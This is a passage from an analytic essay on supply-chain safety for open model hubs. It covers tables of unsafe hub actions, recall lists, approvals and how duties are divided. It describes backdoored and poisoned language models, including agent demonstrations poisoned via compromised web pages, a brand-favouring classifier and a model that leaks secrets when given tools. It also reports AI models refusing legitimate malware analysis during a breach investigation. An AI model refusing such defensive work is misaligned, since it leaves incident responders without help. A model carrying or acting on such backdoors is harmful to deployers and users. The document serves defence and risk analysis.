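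Each controller can act only on its own copy of a model. A hub can stop new downloads, the registry team can withdraw the company's copy, and the deployer can shut down a server that has already loaded the model. If the registry team and the deployer don't hear that the hub has stopped downloads, the model keeps running.

An honest uploader can be wrong about the training data. Boisvert and colleagues studied a scenario in which a developer trains a new agent on demonstrations by an existing agent. If the existing agent visits a compromised web page while producing the demonstrations, it can create poisoned examples without the developer noticing. The developer could then upload a backdoored model while truthfully telling the hub that they had not added a backdoor.

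### Unsafe ways to publish, warn, disable and approve

Some cells in this table describe reported cases, while others describe possibilities.

| Action | Not taken when needed | Taken when harmful | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A hub holds back a repaired model, so people keep using the dangerous version | A hub publishes a repository that steals passwords, such as the fake Privacy Filter | A hub publishes a file before every scan has finished, as with lqc_model | An author deletes an account that programs still rely on, and a stranger registers the name |
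| Warn | A malicious repository shows no warning, as with mistral-7b-utterance | A hub marks so many harmless models as unsafe that users ignore the label | The scan result appears after people have downloaded the file | An uploader replaces a flagged file, and the warning disappears before anyone has scanned the new one |
| Disable | A malicious copy stays available on another service, like timdedid's model on Ollama | A hub disables a harmless model, and products that download it stop working | A hub acts after more than 2,400 downloads, as with Mir2k's and timdedid's models | Action ends with an attacker's known accounts, and new repositories appear, as in the fake Qwen2 campaign |
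| Approve in a registry | A safe model waits so long for approval that staff download another one themselves | A team approves backdoored weights that passed its accuracy tests | A team approves an agent before testing it with the tools it will use | An approval stays in force after the hub has disabled the original |

### Requirements for publishing and warning

The publishing row suggests that programs should not automatically receive a new file before its scans finish. A hub could hold each new version until its scans finish, usually within a few minutes, and serve the previous one in the meantime. It could also prevent strangers from taking over old names by never reassigning the names of deleted accounts.

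The hold would not have stopped the fake qwen2-tiny, because the hub's scanners did not recognise its Python script as malicious. The hold also needs a rule for files that a scanner can't process. Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, so requiring a result from every scanner would hold back many ordinary language models, but exempting large files could have let Mir2k's files through. A hub could instead scan the parts of a large file that don't hold weights, such as the template and any bytes after the last array, though this wouldn't reveal backdoored weights.

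A warning should reach users before their software loads the file. Nguyen and colleagues compare models with ordinary software packages, which programmers can check with tools such as pip-audit and npm audit. These tools look up a project's packages in a database of known flaws and report any matches. There is no mature equivalent for models.

Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable vulnerability records for models, which software could check automatically. They also found that programs built with Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other libraries often download models through the same few Hugging Face functions. A check in those functions could therefore warn users of many libraries. For example, someone whose program loads lxyuan/distilbert-student would see the warning about the model's pickle file without visiting its page.

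Such a system would also deliver every false alarm to more people. The record should therefore distinguish a file that could run code from one that somebody has confirmed as malicious, and the software should stop only for a confirmed malicious file. Fine-tuned versions are harder to cover, because a system that passes warnings from parent to child would miss any version whose uploader didn't name the parent model. Only 22% of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied name one, though some of the others may have no parent.

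### Requirements for disabling and approving

When a hub confirms that a model is malicious, it should stop new downloads and reach the people who already have a copy. One possible control is a public recall list of the cryptographic hashes of confirmed malicious files. Registries and other hubs could check their files against it daily. This would have found the copy of timdedid's model on Ollama.

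A recall list would catch only exact copies of the weights, and it couldn't delete them from a machine whose owner doesn't check the list. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on an April 2024 workshop held with GitHub, notes that once developers release weights openly, they effectively can't shut down the systems others build with those weights.

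Disabling a harmless model also causes a loss, so a hub needs a quick way to reverse mistakes. It could tell the uploader which file led to the block and keep the last version that passed inspection available while staff review an appeal. But if the weights themselves are suspect, an earlier version may have the same backdoor.

Approval of a model in a registry should cover particular files and a particular purpose, and should lapse if either changes or the hub recalls the model. Hashes and signature checks can detect changed files, and a daily check of a recall list can detect a recall. An OpenSSF guide sets out risks, controls, tools and roles for each stage of a machine-learning project, and could help a company decide who performs these checks.

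The purpose matters because a model that is acceptable as a chatbot may be dangerous as an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that safeguards match or exceed a deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the operator has to strengthen them or restrict what the model can do. JFrog's experimental model leaked a secret only when it had a tool for running commands. A company that approved it after testing it as a chatbot should require a new approval before giving it that tool.

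Restricting network access can also limit the damage from a backdoor that a company hasn't found, and it stopped the leak in JFrog's experiment. It wouldn't help with the sentiment classifier that favours a made-up brand, because the classifier's harmful output is an ordinary label that the product is supposed to receive.

### Missing and false feedback

A hub rarely learns what a model did after someone downloaded it. Partnership on AI notes that hosting services can monitor models they run on their own servers, but may be unable to monitor models that people run elsewhere. In that case, the services depend on reports of abuse. Constantly monitoring private machines would also invade users' privacy.

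Deployers may not notice the misbehaviour either. Suppose a shop uses the brand-favouring classifier on 100,000 reviews, 50 of which are unfavourable reviews of that brand. Staff check a random 1% of all labels. The chance that they check at least one of the 50 is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Someone who finds one wrong label will probably treat it as an ordinary error. They would need to find several errors involving the same brand to see a pattern, and would then need to know which hub the classifier came from before they could report it. Partnership on AI recommends that developers, hubs and companies that build applications set up incident-reporting channels, but notes that these work only if people know about them and are willing to use them.

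People who have already downloaded a model may not hear about a takedown. A hub can contact the uploader through their account but may not know who downloaded the files. HiddenLayer published advice for people who had run the fake Privacy Filter, but it could help only those who saw it.

Attackers can also supply false feedback, such as the likes and downloads that probably pushed the fake Privacy Filter up the rankings. A hub could reduce this risk by ignoring activity from new or similarly named accounts when it ranks models, although it would also ignore some real users.

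An attacker who breaks into the hub itself could bypass even correct decisions by its staff. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that leading AI models unexpectedly refused some of the malware analysis Hugging Face needed to investigate the July intrusion. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. A hub's plan for responding to an attack should therefore include tools that won't refuse to analyze malicious code.

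### What the analysis can't measure

The table of unsafe actions does not show how often each one occurs. A stranger might take over an abandoned account once in ten years, while users might miss a warning every day, yet each takes up one cell. *RL-STPA* describes STPA as a method of worst-case analysis. STPA can show that a safeguard is missing, but a hub with a limited budget also needs evidence about how often the problem occurs, how much harm it does and what the safeguard would cost.

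Automating the hazard analysis doesn't show which attacks will happen. Hallajiyan and colleagues report that 63.2% of the vulnerabilities their tool retrieved were relevant, and they rated its attack scenarios 95.3% accurate. These figures describe the quality of the tool's output, but attackers may never try even a highly relevant scenario.

*From Silos to Systems* warns that the results of a hazard analysis can differ drastically depending on which part of a machine-learning system the analysts examine. For example, an analysis that began with the websites used as training data would include the site owners as controllers and might find ways to keep poisoned text out of a model before anyone uploads the model. Whatever the scope, analysts cannot prove that their list of unsafe actions is complete.

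### Dividing the duties

One objection to these requirements is that an open hub can't vouch for millions of uploads. If staff spent 15 minutes on each of Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public model repositories, the review would take about 818,000 hours. The company's roughly 250 employees would need nearly two years, even if they did nothing else and nobody uploaded another model. Fifteen minutes is also far too short to search a large model for backdoors.

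Partnership on AI raises two further problems with reviewing models before publication, though it discusses reviewing their documentation, not their weights. Developers often publish many versions as they work, so reviewing each one would slow them down. A hub that approved each upload might also become a publisher instead of a neutral platform. Small developers could lose the most from this change, since a hub responsible for every model might prefer well-known companies.

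These are good reasons not to require a hub to guarantee the behaviour of every model, but they don't excuse it from responsibility for what it can control. The essay *Responsibility follows control* points out that open weights can divide control among the organisation that creates a model, the hub that distributes it, the team that fine-tunes it and the company that builds it into a product. Duties can be divided among them in the same way.

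| Who | What they control | Reasonable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Training, file formats and release notes | Use a format without code, name the parent model, describe the training data, sign every file and announce security fixes |
| Hub | Publication, rankings, warnings and account names | Scan uploads, check what it promotes, act on reports, retire old names and announce recalls |
| Library developers | How software loads models by default | Block code by default, show the hub's warnings and refuse recalled files |
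| User | Which version runs, and what data and tools it can reach | Keep to an inspected version, test it for the intended purpose, limit its access and report incidents |

The user may be one person running a model at home or a company with its own registry. A company can assign a security team to test models, but a student probably can't. Library developers can protect even users who have never heard of pickle, as PyTorch's developers did when they made its restricted loader the default.

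A hub should also take more responsibility for a repository it puts at the top of a list that users consult when choosing what to download than for an obscure one it only hosts. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 promoted repositories would take 250 hours, which is manageable for a company of Hugging Face's size. Even a short check of the fake Privacy Filter might have led a reviewer to ask why an account called Open-OSS was publishing OpenAI's model with instructions to run a script.

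Dividing duties can leave gaps if everyone expects someone else to act. Nguyen and colleagues find that such a gap already exists, with libraries offering optional protections, hubs displaying warnings, and programmers relying on the defaults. A malicious publisher will ignore the duties in the first row, so the other parties can't depend on a publisher's description of its own model.

A recall list would need a clear owner for the same reason. Someone has to confirm each entry, settle disputes with uploaders and pay for the work. Large hubs are the obvious candidates because they already investigate reports before disabling models, but they would also have to accept reports about copies on other services, which they cannot disable.
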